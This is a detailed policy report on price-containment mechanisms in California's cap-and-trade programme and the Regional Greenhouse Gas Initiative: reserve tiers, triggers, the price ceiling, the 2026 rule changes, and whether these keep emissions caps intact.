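So far the reserve has only taken allowances out of the market. It has taken at least 194 million from the 2013 to 2025 budgets (calculated), including those now set aside for ceiling sales, and none has been used to cover emissions.

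The California reserve's record doesn't show whether it could hold the price at $65.31. That would depend on how many allowances firms wanted at that price, and the price has never come close enough to test this. RGGI's reserve has sold out, so it provides better evidence.

The reserve may also have had an effect without making any sales. A firm that knows it can probably buy allowances at about $65 has less reason to bank many of them as insurance against a higher price. This could lower today's auction price and lead firms to cut emissions less. Auction prices alone don't show how large this effect is, because they also respond to the economy and to expected changes in the budgets.

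It is also hard to tell from the absence of buyers whether the trigger is too high or the cap is too loose. *California carbon market rises slightly before pivotal CARB vote* (von Kaenel, 2026) reports that the May 2026 auction cleared less than $1 above the price floor, which suggests that supply was plentiful.

### What changed in 2026

CARB's board adopted amendments in May 2026 that took effect on 1 September. They keep the formula for the tier prices but enlarge the reserve, and CARB will offer sales less often.

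CARB must add 13,043,000 allowances to tier 1 during 2026. They come from the budgets for 2031 to 2045, and the amount taken from each year's budget falls from about 1.5 million to 0.3 million. CARB's staff had proposed setting aside 1% of each of those budgets, partly to make the two tiers more equal in size. The September sale notice still listed the old stock because CARB issued it the day before the amendments took effect.

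The auction price that triggers an extra sale has risen from 60% to 80% of tier 1, or from $39.19 to $52.25 at 2026 prices. CARB staff explained that prices had passed 60% more often than expected, which obliged CARB to organise sales that nobody wanted. None of the auctions in the table reached 80%. CARB's *Reserve Sale Information* page still describes the old rule.

The new threshold could matter if prices rose suddenly. Suppose a February auction cleared at $50 and the market price jumped to $75 in April. Under the old rule, firms could have bought allowances at the tier 1 price at the end of June. Now they would have to wait until the end of September. That is still before the November deadline, so the change affects prices during the year more than the cost of complying.

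CARB also protected the reserve from its budget cuts. The staff proposed removing 118 million allowances from the budgets for 2027 to 2030, all of them from the supply for auctions and free allocation. They had studied scenarios that took allowances from the reserve and ceiling accounts instead, but decided that this would increase the risk of price spikes. As a result, the reserve now contains more allowances than the state is removing from those four budgets, so selling all of it by 2030 would more than reverse the cut.

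### Whether the cap stays intact

CARB's staff write that the programme's measures to limit costs work "without compromising the environmental goals of the Program". This is correct for the reserve in accounting terms, because the budgets already include every allowance in it. But holding an allowance back prevents emissions only if a firm would otherwise have used it.

Suppose the regulator of Ash and Birch has a base cap of 100 tons. It holds back 10 allowances in the first year and sells them during a boom several years later. The table compares a first year in which allowances are scarce with one in which the firms have more than they need.

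| | Scarce | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| First-year emissions without a cap | 120 | 85 |
| First-year emissions with all 100 allowances on sale | 100 | 85 |
| First-year emissions with 10 held back | 90 | 85 |
| Emissions prevented by holding them back | 10 | 0 |
| Extra emissions after the later sale | 10 | 10 |

When allowances are scarce, the reserve moves 10 tons of emissions from one year to another. When there is a surplus, filling the reserve prevents no emissions, and selling its allowances later lets firms emit 10 tons that they could not have emitted if the regulator had cancelled the allowances. The caps add up to the same total in both cases, but in the second case that total was too high from the start.

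Banking weakens this objection. Without a reserve, Ash and Birch could have bought the 10 surplus allowances cheaply, banked them and used them in the boom, so the surplus would have loosened the cap either way. A reserve at least makes firms pay the trigger price for those allowances.

Many of the allowances that California held back in the early years were probably not scarce. The first auction cleared nine cents above the minimum price of $10, and the 20.9 million unsold allowances that CARB moved into the reserve were plainly surplus. Cullenward's estimate of the bank at the end of 2024 is more than twice the size of the reserve. The evidence of scarcity is better for November 2023, when firms bid for 1.65 times the allowances on offer and paid $38.73 each. The claim that the reserve leaves the cap intact is therefore weakest for the 81.2 million allowances from before 2021, about half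 the stock.

If CARB sold the entire reserve by 2030, firms could emit 94.3 million tons more over 2021 to 2030 than the budgets for those years allow, because that many of the reserve's allowances come from budgets before 2021 or after 2030 (calculated). Total emissions through 2045 would still be within the sum of the budgets, but California also has a target for 2030. CARB's staff warn that if the trigger prices are too low, firms could draw on the reserve early and the programme might fail to meet that target. If the prices are too high, they expect unnecessary costs and more production moving out of the state.

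Offsets create another problem. According to the staff report, CARB used to make room for offsets under the cap by moving allowances into the reserve. That works only while those allowances remain unsold, because firms that bought them could use both the offsets and the allowances that were supposed to balance them. Starting with the 2028 budget, CARB will set aside allowances for offsets in a separate account and permanently retire one for each offset used, so it cannot sell them later.

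## California's price ceiling, with unlimited sales at a fixed price

If firms bought all the allowances in California's reserve, the price ceiling would apply, and the programme would work like a carbon tax, with a fixed price and no limit on emissions.

The ceiling comes from AB 398, a 2017 state law. Companies in the programme had wanted more certainty about prices, according to the Independent Emissions Market Advisory Committee (IEMAC, 2026), a panel that reports to CARB and the Legislature each year. If CARB created permits to sell at the ceiling, the law required it to spend the proceeds on reducing emissions elsewhere, by at least one ton per permit. A second law, AB 1207, removed that requirement in 2025.

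### How high the ceiling is

AB 398 let CARB set the ceiling price but required it to consider the full social cost of a ton of emissions, meaning the harm it does; the effect on households, businesses and the state's economy; the risk that production and its emissions would leave California; the cost per ton of meeting the state's targets; the auction floor price; and the reserve's 2020 prices. The law did not assign weights to these factors, so the ceiling mixes harm with affordability and is not an estimate of either. IEMAC uses two values for climate harm, $50 and $200 a ton, when it compares energy prices with the full cost of energy to society. The 2026 ceiling is about twice the lower value and half the higher one.

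CARB set the ceiling at $65 for 2021, which put the second reserve tier's price exactly halfway between the first tier's price and the ceiling. Like the tier prices, the ceiling rises by 5% plus inflation each year. The 2021 and 2025 prices below are from CARB's *Detailed Price Ceiling Sale Requirements and Instructions* (2025). The others are calculated from the increases in the reserve prices and could be off by a cent.

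| Year | Price ceiling | An auction price that year | Auction price as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $65.00 | $17.80 (February) | 27% |
| 2022 | $72.29 | – | – |
| 2023 | $81.50 | $38.73 (November) | 48% |
| 2024 | $88.22 | $37.02 (May) | 42% |
| 2025 | $94.92 | – | – |
| 2026 | $102.52 | $32.48 (August) | 32% |

If the formula stays the same, the ceiling will be about $259 in 2045, in 2026 dollars.

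No firm has ever bought a permit at the ceiling. IEMAC reports that market prices have never come close to it, and CARB's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026), the staff report that proposed the 2026 amendments, says that nobody has needed it. CARB moved 77,687,922 allowances into the account for ceiling sales in 2021, and in December 2024 the account still held the same number of allowances and no price ceiling units.

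The account's contents show that firms bought nothing from the reserve before 2021 either, a period missing from the reserve's own record. Of the account's allowances, 40,611,000 came from the old reserve, exactly the third of the original stock that CARB had offered for sale in those years. The other 37.1 million came from the 2016 and 2017 budgets and had gone unsold at auction for more than two years.

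### How a ceiling sale would work

Section 95915 of the state's regulations allows a ceiling sale only in the weeks between the last reserve sale and the November deadline, and only if the reserve is empty and a California firm is still short of allowances and offsets. The firms eligible to take part are the same as for a reserve sale.

A firm that qualifies sends cash, without bidding, during a short window, which in 2025 would have run from 15 to 24 October. CARB divides the payment by the ceiling price and rounds down to a whole number of permits. The firm may buy only enough permits to cover its shortfall.

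CARB first sells the allowances in the ceiling account. If there are too few to meet demand, it fills the same share of each firm's purchase with allowances and creates price ceiling units for the rest. Allowances and units cost the same and go straight into the firm's compliance account. Firms cannot trade the units or save them for later years.

Nobody can resell these permits, but the ceiling should still hold down the market price. Suppose the reserve were empty and traders offered $120 for an allowance in early October. A firm could sell them its allowances, buy permits at the $102.52 ceiling to cover its own emissions, and make $17.48 a ton. If enough firms did this, the market price would fall back towards the ceiling.

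CARB can sell unlimited units at the ceiling price, but firms would have to buy all the ordinary allowances in the reserve and the ceiling account before CARB created any units. Once CARB adds this year's 13 million allowances to the reserve, the two will hold about 247 million, nearly as many as the 2026 base cap. Buying them all would cost firms about $20.7 billion at 2026 prices (calculated).

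### A firm that is 100,000 tons short

Suppose a refinery is 100,000 tons short in October 2026, and both the reserve and the ceiling account are empty. The refinery pays CARB $10,252,000 and receives 100,000 price ceiling units. CARB rounds down to whole units, so a payment of $10.25 million would leave the refinery 20 units short. If the refinery missed the deadline, it would owe 400,000 allowances, so it has a strong reason to pay.

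The effect on total emissions depends on what happens to the money from sales at the ceiling. The table shows several cases with invented costs per ton, starting with one where the ceiling account still has enough allowances.

| What the refinery gets and what its money buys | Emissions beyond the base caps | Real reductions elsewhere | Net effect in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances from the ceiling account | 0 | 0 | 0 |
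| Units, with reductions at $40 a ton | 100,000 | 256,300 | −156,300 |
| Units, with one ton of reductions for each | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Units, with one ton for each, half of which would have happened anyway | 100,000 | 50,000 | +50,000 |
| Units, with reductions at $200 a ton | 100,000 | 51,260 | +48,740 |
| Units, with rebates that cut no emissions | 100,000 | 0 | +100,000 |

The first row shows no extra emissions because the allowances in the ceiling account come from past budgets. But almost half of them went unsold when CARB first auctioned them, so the objection to selling old surplus allowances from the reserve applies to them too.

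AB 398's replacement rule applied only to money from price ceiling units, so it never covered those allowances. If the account still holds its 77.7 million allowances and firms are 100 million tons short in total, the refinery receives 77,687 allowances and 22,313 units for the same payment. Under the old rule, CARB would have had to replace only 22,313 of the refinery's 100,000 tons.

### Whether CARB could have replaced every ton

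The old text of section 95915, which Justia reproduces in *Administration of Price Ceiling Sales*, required reductions to be real, permanent, quantifiable, verifiable, enforceable by CARB, and additional, meaning that no law required them and they would not have happened anyway. AB 398 did not mention offsets in this context, but IEMAC says people generally assumed that CARB would buy them, because offsets must meet almost identical criteria.

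At today's prices, the money would have been more than enough. CARB's staff describe offsets as cheaper than allowances, and the $102.52 from one unit could buy at least three offset credits. But offsets would probably cost more in a year when firms reach the ceiling, because firms use them too and would compete with CARB for credits if allowances cost over $100.

The quantity of credits available is a more serious problem. IEMAC's figures imply that firms used about 26.2 million offset credits from 2022 to 2024, or 8.7 million a year. If firms bought 50 million price ceiling units one autumn, about a fifth of the 2026 base cap, CARB would need as many credits as firms would use in almost six years at that rate. A higher price would attract more projects, but forest and farm projects take time to deliver reductions.

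The old rule set no deadline for the replacement. A firm surrenders units for emissions that have already happened, so the reductions would usually have come after the emissions, perhaps by several years. A delay of a few years makes little difference to the climate if the reductions do happen, but it matters more for a target tied to a particular year, such as California's 2030 target.

Additionality is the hardest condition to prove. CARB's offset rules compare a project with a "business-as-usual scenario", meaning what could reasonably be expected without money from credits, given current laws and economic trends. A project earns credits only for reductions beyond a baseline calculated with a CARB-approved method. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the money. An owner paid to leave a forest standing may never have planned to log it, in which case CARB would count a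 reduction that did not happen. IEMAC has raised concerns about the quality of California's offsets in several reports. A 2025 law, SB 840, requires all the offset methods to be updated by 2029, and IEMAC thinks it is too early to say whether the updates will help.

Subsidies for electric cars have the same weakness. As an invented example, suppose the state spent the refinery's $10.25 million on 2,050 rebates of $5,000, and each electric car avoided 30 tons over its lifetime. If every buyer would otherwise have chosen a petrol car, the rebates would save 61,500 tons at $167 each. If half the buyers would have gone electric anyway, the rebates would save 30,750 tons at $333 each. IEMAC expects that reductions from vehicles and buildings could cost more than the ceiling price, in which case the revenue would not replace every ton.

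A further problem with such subsidies is that they may not reduce total emissions, because California's cap already covers petrol and natural gas. When a driver switches to an electric car, the fuel supplier needs fewer allowances. If the market is still at the ceiling, firms buy fewer price ceiling units and total emissions fall. If the price has dropped below the ceiling, other firms can use the spare allowances, and total emissions may not fall. Offsets avoid this problem because they cut emissions from sources outside the cap.

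### What AB 1207 changed

AB 1207 changed how California can spend the money from price ceiling units. It deleted the ton-for-ton condition and made the money available "upon appropriation by the Legislature". The permitted purposes include household rebates and incentives for zero-emission vehicles and energy-efficient homes, but the list is open-ended. The law did not change the formula for the ceiling price or the unlimited supply of units.

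CARB's final order for the 2026 regulation follows the law by removing the condition from section 95915 and directing the money to a new California Climate Mitigation Fund. Since 1 September 2026, CARB has therefore had no duty to replace emissions that price ceiling units permit, though its sale instructions from January 2025 still describe the old duty. In the accounting rule, AB 398 required the replacement reductions, Q, to be at least as large as the number of units, U, but Q can now be zero.

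The Legislature's change is understandable, because the programme would cost households most in the years when the ceiling raised money, and a rebate would return some of that money to them. IEMAC estimates that the programme added about 26 cents to a gallon of petrol in 2023, or 5% of the price. At the 2026 ceiling, it would add roughly 70 cents (calculated from the November 2023 auction price).

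The state's budget could also influence how the Legislature spends revenue from ceiling sales. SB 840 sets out about $4.35 billion a year in spending from ordinary auction revenue. According to IEMAC, CARB's staff project that this auction revenue will never reach that level and will fall every year. A sale of 10 million price ceiling units would raise just over $1 billion. Legislators short of money for existing programmes would be tempted to spend it on those programmes instead of buying replacement reductions. This is an inference, since no ceiling sale has yet raised any money.

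### Proposals for keeping the cap intact

IEMAC warns that AB 1207 could allow essentially unlimited emissions at the ceiling with nothing to make up for them. The Environmental Defense Fund (2026), a large American environmental group, told CARB in a letter that the change could leave "a massive gap" in the cap. The two judgements are not independent, because Katelyn Roedner Sutter, who directs the group's work in California, co-wrote IEMAC's chapter on the subject and signed the group's letter.

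Both want the state to decide how it would replace the emissions before it ever needs to. IEMAC offers three options, which the state could combine:

| Use of the money | Likely cost per ton | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles and buildings | Possibly above the ceiling | Some buyers would have switched anyway |
| Forests and other natural land in California | Possibly below the ceiling | Similar to offsets |
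| Existing offsets | Possibly below the ceiling | Doubts about quality, and most benefits go to other states |

For natural land, IEMAC mentions a proposal by the Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group. Landowners would sign legally binding agreements to conserve working forests, and the state would buy credits for the carbon the forests store. Unlike an ordinary offset buyer, the state could choose forests that also protect wildlife or reduce climate risks.

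The Environmental Defense Fund suggests that the Legislature spend part of the money on replacement reductions and return the rest to consumers. If a credit cost $30, replacing the refinery's 100,000 tons would take $3 million and leave about $7.25 million for rebates. Even if only half the credits represented real reductions, the state could buy twice as many and still have about $4.25 million left. The Legislature would have to choose between replacing the emissions and paying rebates only if real reductions cost nearly as much as the ceiling price. That could happen in a severe shortage, but in a milder one the state could probably replace every ton and still have money for rebates.

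IEMAC's members present the choice as political. They observe that a higher ceiling might justify more spending on broad rebates, because consumers would pay more, while a lower ceiling might justify more spending on reductions. They formally recommend only that policymakers weigh the trade-offs and look for ways to pursue both aims.

In January 2026, before the Environmental Defense Fund sent its letter, CARB's staff wrote that AB 1207 directed the change and that the Legislature would still have the "flexibility" to fund ton-for-ton reductions or to use the money for other priorities. That is a fair account of the law, since CARB cannot decide how the Legislature spends money. But in the same report, they also wrote that reserve and ceiling sales provide allowances at set prices "while ensuring the environmental integrity of the Program". CARB can no longer promise this for price ceiling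 units. The final regulation kept the deletion and put no conditions on the money beyond those in the law.

The Environmental Defense Fund also asked CARB to tighten the cap after 2030. CARB declined in its *Summary of Comments and Agency Response*, saying that the planned budgets already match the state's targets for 2030 and 2045. But CARB would issue price ceiling units on top of those budgets, and AB 1207 requires emissions from the covered firms to fall at least in line with the targets. CARB could reconcile these sales with that requirement by cutting later budgets by one allowance for every unit it sold, much as it will retire an allowance for every offset from the 2028 budget onwards, but Section 95915 does not require it to do so.

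## RGGI's reserve, added on top of the cap

California has never sold an allowance from its reserve, but the RGGI states have sold about 50 million from theirs. They introduced their Cost Containment Reserve in 2014 and have released allowances from it in seven of the thirteen years since. Each allowance sold from it is added to the base cap and lets a power plant emit another ton.

RGGI's reserve sold out and California's had no buyers at nearly the same market price, mainly because their trigger prices differ. RGGI's March 2026 auction cleared at $24.99 per short ton, or about $27.55 per metric ton, and California's May auction cleared at $28.81. But RGGI's trigger was equivalent to about $20 per metric ton, while the cheapest allowances in California's reserve cost $65.31.

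### Size and trigger price

In 2014 the reserve held 5 million allowances and had a trigger price of $4.00, according to Potomac Economics. From 2015 to 2019 it held 10 million a year, while the trigger rose from $6.00 to $10.51. In 2020 the reserve held 11.8 million, with a trigger of $10.77. Since 2021 it has equalled 10% of the year's cap. The trigger was $13.00 in 2021 and rises 7% a year, reaching $18.22 in 2026.

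Unlike California's formula, RGGI's ignores inflation. California's tier 1 price rose by 58% between 2021 and 2026, and RGGI's trigger rose by 40%.

The states refill the reserve each January but, unlike California, they do not carry over what they failed to sell the year before.

The 10% reserve is also slightly larger than it sounds, because since 2021 the states have based it on their original cap. From 2014 to 2025, they issued fewer allowances than the original caps provided for, to absorb surpluses that firms had banked. In 2024 the original cap was 84.2 million allowances and the states planned to issue 69.4 million, so the reserve of 8.4 million added 12% to the planned supply.

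### How an auction releases the reserve

RGGI adds its reserve allowances to an ordinary quarterly auction, whereas California sells its own in separate sales at a fixed price. Bidders in the RGGI auction don't bid for reserve allowances separately, so anyone who qualifies for the auction can buy them, including investors with no emissions to cover.

RGGI's *Auction Notice for CO2 Allowance Auction 73* (2026) describes how the reserve is released. The auction manager ranks the sealed bids from highest to lowest and finds the interim clearing price, at which the bids would use up the initial offering (the allowances on sale before any release). If this price is above the trigger, the manager adds reserve allowances until the price falls to the trigger or the reserve is empty. The highest bidders then receive their allowances at the final price.

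RGGI's *CO2 Allowance Auctions Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives an example with an initial offering of 100,000 allowances, a reserve of 50,000 and a trigger of $13.00. The bids include the following:

| Bid price | Allowances wanted | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| $13.70 and above | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| $13.50 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| $13.45 | 9,000 | 119,000 |
| $13.30 | 10,000 | 129,000 |
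| $13.05 | 7,000 | 136,000 |
| $13.00 | 12,000 | 148,000 |
| $12.68 | 20,000 | 168,000 |

The bids at $13.70 and above take the whole initial offering. When bids match the offering exactly, the next-highest bid sets the price, so the interim clearing price is $13.50. That is above the trigger, so the manager releases 48,000 allowances from the reserve, enough to fill every bid down to $13.00. All the winners pay $13.00, and the other 2,000 reserve allowances remain available for later auctions that year.

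Suppose the reserve had contained only 20,000 allowances, bringing the total for sale to 120,000. Bids of $13.45 and above would have taken 119,000, and the bidder at $13.30 would have received the last 1,000. The auction would have cleared at $13.30, because the manager would have had nothing left to offer the remaining bidders. The trigger is the lowest price at which the states will sell reserve allowances, but it does not limit what firms may have to pay.

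In this example, the release also increases the states' revenue from $1.35 million (100,000 allowances at $13.50) to $1.92 million (148,000 allowances at $13.00; calculated).

### Auction 71

The states initially offered 18,234,876 allowances at their 71st auction on 11 March 2026, and 52 bidders asked for 3.3 times that number, according to Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report for Auction 71* (2026). At prices above the $18.22 trigger, bidders sought more allowances than the initial offering, so the auction manager opened the reserve.

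All 7,853,278 reserve allowances sold, bringing the total to 26,088,154, or 43% more than the initial offering. Even so, the auction cleared at $24.99, so buyers of reserve allowances paid 37% more than the trigger price. RGGI (2026) reported revenue of $652 million, of which about $196 million came from the reserve (calculated).

Without the reserve, the same bidders would have competed for 18.2 million allowances, and the price would have been at least as high. The highest bid was $80.

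Potomac also published the median bid, weighted by quantity. It was $24.28, so bidders wanted about 30 million allowances at that price or above. If the bids had stayed the same, selling another 4 million allowances, about half as many as the reserve contained, would have lowered the clearing price by only 71 cents (calculated). Lowering it to $18.22 would have taken more allowances.

The sale left the ten states with no reserve for the other three auctions of 2026. Virginia rejoined in July with its own reserve of 1,148,000 allowances. That reserve sold out in September, according to the New York blogger Roger Caiazza in *RGGI Isn’t Working, Can’t Work As Configured, and Won’t Work*.

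### Every release since 2014

The table lists all reserve releases up to March 2026. The trigger prices and quantities come from Potomac and from RGGI's auction announcements, including RGGI (2025), and the caps come mostly from RGGI. "Original cap" means the cap before the states deducted old surpluses, and "base cap" means what they planned to issue after the deduction. The shares are calculated from these figures.

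| Auction | Trigger | Allowances released | Reserve emptied | Clearing price | Share of original cap | Share of base cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.00 | 5.0 million | Yes | $4.00 or more | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 2015 | $6.00 | 10.0 million | Yes | $6.00 or more | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| 2021 | $13.00 | 3.9 million | No | $13.00 | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| December 2023 | $14.88 | 5.6 million | No | $14.88 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
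| March 2024 | $15.92 | 8.4 million | Yes | $16.00 | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| March 2025 | $17.03 | 8.1 million | Yes | $19.76 | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| March 2026 | $18.22 | 7.9 million | Yes | $24.99 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Total | | 48.9 million | | | | |

(The caps for 2021 and 2023 include Virginia, which left at the end of 2023.)

The September 2026 sale of Virginia's reserve brings the total sold to about 50 million allowances, or 39% of the roughly 127 million the states could have released over the whole period. These sales added about 5% to the base caps for 2014 to 2026. But half of the allowances were sold in the last three years, when they added more than 11% to the base caps.

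The reserve held the price at the trigger only when it had allowances left. In 2021 and in December 2023, bidders bought part of the reserve and the auction cleared at the trigger. Potomac thinks the 2023 release slowed the rise in prices. In each March auction since then, the reserve has sold out and the auction has cleared above the trigger, by 8 cents in 2024, $2.73 in 2025 and $6.77 in 2026.

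In March 2024, the initial offering was about 15.9 million allowances, according to Potomac Economics' *Auction 63 Market Monitor Report* (2024), so RGGI's reserve increased the sale by more than half. It did so again in 2025. But the states have one reserve for the whole year, and bidders can buy all of it at the first auction. In September 2025, bids above the trigger price again exceeded the offering, but the reserve was already empty, and the auction cleared at $22.25, as RGGI (2025) reported.

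Buyers could also predict the last two releases. The December 2024 auction cleared at $20.05, well above the $17.03 trigger for 2025, and the September 2025 price of $22.25 was well above the $18.22 trigger for 2026. A reserve is meant to respond to unexpectedly high prices. When its trigger is below the current price, it works more like a scheduled increase in the cap that firms can plan on.

A high price also doesn't have to mean that allowances are scarce. When the states first sold from the reserve in 2014, firms had started the year with 140 million surplus allowances, about 1.7 times that year's base cap. Potomac's figures don't show why the price still reached the trigger. The states had just cut the cap from 165 million in 2013 to 91 million before the deduction, so firms may have wanted to save allowances for stricter years.

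The states later took back at least some of the early releases. Potomac notes that the 15 million allowances from 2014 and 2015 increased the surplus that firms held at the end of 2020. The states then planned to deduct that entire surplus, 95,451,650 allowances according to RGGI's *TABA Announcement* (2021), from the caps for 2021 to 2025. They reduced the deduction when Virginia left. The lower caps cancelled out any early reserve allowances still unused in 2020, so those allowances did not have to raise total emissions.

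The roughly 35 million allowances released since 2021 might not be reversed in this way, because the states decided in their latest review against another deduction for banked allowances. In the accounting rule, these releases increase R without a matching deduction from C. The new caps fall faster than the old ones, which should draw down the bank, but the states have also made the reserve much larger.

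### Two tiers from 2027

The states completed their third programme review in July 2025, almost four years after starting it. From 2027, the reserve will have two tiers of about 11.75 million allowances each. Tier 1 continues the old trigger price, which will be $19.50, and the new tier 2 will have a trigger price of $29.25. Both prices will rise by 7% a year.

The auction manager will open tier 2 when the bids above its trigger exceed the initial offering and the available tier 1 allowances combined. Suppose the first auction of 2027 has an initial offering of 17 million:

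| Wanted at $19.50 or more | Wanted at $29.25 or more | Tier 1 sold | Tier 2 sold | Clearing price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 10 million | 8 million | 0 | $19.50 |
| 35 million | 20 million | 11.75 million | 0 | Between $19.50 and $29.25 |
| 45 million | 35 million | 11.75 million | 6.25 million | $29.25 |
| 55 million | 45 million | 11.75 million | 11.75 million | $29.25 or higher |

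As before, all the winners pay the clearing price, including those whose allowances came from tier 1.

The 2027 cap for the ten states is 69.8 million allowances. If both tiers of the reserve sell out, supply will be 93.3 million, about a third more. Plants in those states emitted about 86 million short tons in 2025, so with the full reserve they could emit more in 2027 than in 2025 without using any banked allowances.

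The reserve will also stay the same size while the cap falls. The old rule of 10% would have reduced it along with the cap, but the new model rule fixes the number of allowances in each tier for every year. RGGI gives the cap for 2027 and the average annual decrease after that, which is about 8.5 million until 2033 and 2.4 million from then until 2037. From these figures it is possible to calculate the rest:

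| Year | Base cap | Both tiers | Reserve as share of cap | Total if both sell out | Tier 1 trigger | Tier 2 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 69.8 million | 23.5 million | 34% | 93.3 million | $19.50 | $29.25 |
| 2030 | 44.2 million | 23.5 million | 53% | 67.7 million | $24 | $36 |
| 2033 | 18.6 million | 23.5 million | 127% | 42.1 million | $29 | $44 |
| 2037 | 9.0 million | 23.5 million | 260% | 32.5 million | $38 | $58 |

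The reserve will exceed the cap from 2033, and by 2036 each tier alone will be larger than the cap. From 2027 to 2037, the base caps add up to about 360 million allowances and the two reserve tiers add up to 258.5 million, so selling the whole reserve every year would increase total supply by 72%.

These figures exclude Virginia, which must align its programme with the new rules by January 2027. If Virginia sets its tiers in the same proportion to its cap as the other states, the totals will be higher but the percentages will stay the same.

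Whether the new rules are stricter than the old ones depends on the price. Under the old rules, the cap for the ten states would have fallen from 75.7 million in 2027 to 67.3 million in 2030, with a 10% reserve. The table compares the total supply for those four years, assuming both caps fall in even steps.

| Outcome in 2027–2030 | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve sales | 286 million | 228 million |
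| Old reserve or tier 1 sells out every year | 315 million | 275 million |
| Old reserve or both tiers sell out every year | 315 million | 322 million |

The new rules allow much less pollution than the old ones if prices stay below the tier 2 trigger, but slightly more until 2030 if prices are high enough to empty both tiers. After 2030, the cap's steeper decline should make the new rules stricter even if the reserve sells out, although the old caps were only fixed up to 2030.

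At current prices, both tiers will quite likely open. *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026) reports that the September 2026 auction cleared at $37.65, above both triggers for 2027. If the price stayed there, it would be above the tier 2 trigger until 2030 and the tier 1 trigger until 2036 (calculated).

But the September price may be a poor guide to 2027. Plants have to cover their 2024 to 2026 emissions by 1 March 2027 and can't use 2027 allowances to do so, so the new reserve can't relieve a shortage before that deadline. Xpansiv, which runs environmental commodity markets, expected the supply of allowances for 2024 to 2026 to be tight in its *RGGI Market Update July 2026* (2026). Prices could drop after the deadline, and the extra supply would also push them down.

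Traders seem to have thought that the larger reserve would matter. Argus, which reports on commodity prices, recorded a fall of almost 9% in allowance prices on 3 July 2025, the day the states announced the new rules. Market participants expected the second tier and the lack of a new deduction for banked allowances to push prices down despite the much lower cap. The price later regained more than half of the loss.

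### The states' reasons and the critics' answer

The states say they enlarged the reserve so that power plants can get enough allowances to meet electricity demand and to protect consumers more from high prices, and they also mention grid reliability. New York's environmental and energy agencies, DEC and NYSERDA, give similar reasons for the rules they have adopted, and add that the new cap should bring affordable emission cuts sooner while keeping allowances available in the long term. Money from reserve sales goes to the states, which spend much of their auction revenue on energy efficiency and help with electricity bills.

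This probably explains why the reserve does not shrink with the cap. When a cap is 80 million tons, a reserve of 10% can cover a cold winter or the closure of a nuclear plant. In 2037, a reserve of 10% would have been only 0.9 million allowances, too few to cover a year's emissions from even a few large gas plants. The amount of electricity the region might unexpectedly need from fossil fuels does not fall just because the states have lowered the cap. This supports a fixed reserve, though not 23.5 million allowances in particular. The reasoning is inferred from the states' stated aims, as they do not spell it out.

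*Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Will See Improvements*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, praises the design because both prices and emissions can absorb part of a shock. If electricity demand is higher than expected, allowance prices rise and the states release more allowances. If demand is low, the states will not sell allowances below the new floor price of $9, up from $2.69 in 2026. The design is the supply curve with several steps that Murray and colleagues recommended, with one more step added. However, the curve tracks harm only if someone has chosen the steps with harm in mind, and the states justify theirs by affordability and reliability.

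So far the reserve has only added allowances. Since 2021, most of the states have also had an Emissions Containment Reserve, which lets them withhold up to 10% of their allowances when the price is low. They have never used it, because prices have stayed above its trigger, and they will replace it in 2027 with the higher floor.

Acadia Center's *RGGI States Finalize Program Updates to Support Clean Air and Affordable Energy* describes the two-tier reserve as a way to manage volatile costs "while maintaining cap integrity". That is true only if the cap means the base cap plus the whole reserve, which together limit the states to about 618 million allowances from 2027 to 2037. But the states usually announce the base cap, which falls to 9 million tons in 2037. If the full reserve were sold, plants could emit 32.5 million tons that year, more than three times as much. According to Resources,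 several states aim to eliminate carbon emissions from electricity by 2035 or 2040, and even the base cap stops short of that.

The loudest critics complain, by contrast, that the reserve does too little about cost. *RGGI Auction Clearing Price Results* (2026), a guest post on Watts Up With That?, a blog opposed to most climate policy, argues that the states' cost containment tools "can no longer do the job they were designed to do" and calls for a pause in the programme. The sales since 2024 support part of this argument. The reserve has sold out at the first auction of each year, and the price has moved further above the trigger each time. But the states never promised to hold the price at the trigger, and if the reserve were large enough to guarantee that, the cap would no longer limit emissions.

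Caiazza, the New York blogger, blames the cap itself. It will fall each year by more than 10% of its 2025 level, and he says the region has never sustained cuts at that rate. He estimated in May 2026 that the bank of surplus allowances could run out as early as 2032.

His point about the pace is strong. According to Resources, emissions in the RGGI states have fallen by roughly half since 2009. Even if both tiers sell out every year, supply in 2033 will be 42.1 million allowances, about half of what plants emitted in 2025. Unless they use banked allowances, plants would have to cut emissions by about half again in eight years, when the last such cut took about sixteen. The reserve makes this easier by allowing another 23.5 million tons a year, but it does not slow the annual decline in supply, because its size stays the same.

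If the cuts prove too difficult, the states can change the cap as well as sell allowances from the reserve. They have agreed to start a fourth review by 2028, five years before the reserve would exceed the cap, and to consider adjusting the caps for the years before 2037 if reliability or affordability requires it.

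## Changes to allowance supply made by officials in 2026

The RGGI states sought more allowances well before their next review. Their 2026 reserve had sold out in March, the price kept rising, and by September they were auctioning allowances dating back as far as 2012. In California, where allowances were cheap, CARB set up a pool of 118.3 million allowances for manufacturers after its staff had proposed taking the same number off the market. In both cases, officials chose to supply the allowances, and no high price triggered their release automatically.

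### RGGI's price rise in the spring

RGGI's March auction cleared at $24.99. The price had reached $40.30 by 27 April and passed $42 the next day, according to the investment firm Alpha Inception in *RGGI Is Not Functioning as Intended* (2026). On 29 April, RGGI announced that Virginia would rejoin on 1 July. Most traders had expected it to rejoin in January 2027, according to Xpansiv's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) Quarterly Market Report* (2026). Futures for December 2026, which are contracts to buy allowances that month at a price agreed in advance, peaked at $55.65 on 4 May.

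Xpansiv calls the announcement the catalyst for the rise. But more than half of the increase since the March auction had happened by 28 April, so the announcement can explain only the rest. Some traders may have expected Virginia's return. Based on its own internal analysis, Alpha Inception thinks the rise happened because power companies expected to burn more fuel for data centres over several years and were trying to buy all the allowances for that extra fuel at once, in auctions that sell none for future years. The firm suggested that the states delay Virginia's entry until January and consider a price cap of around $20.

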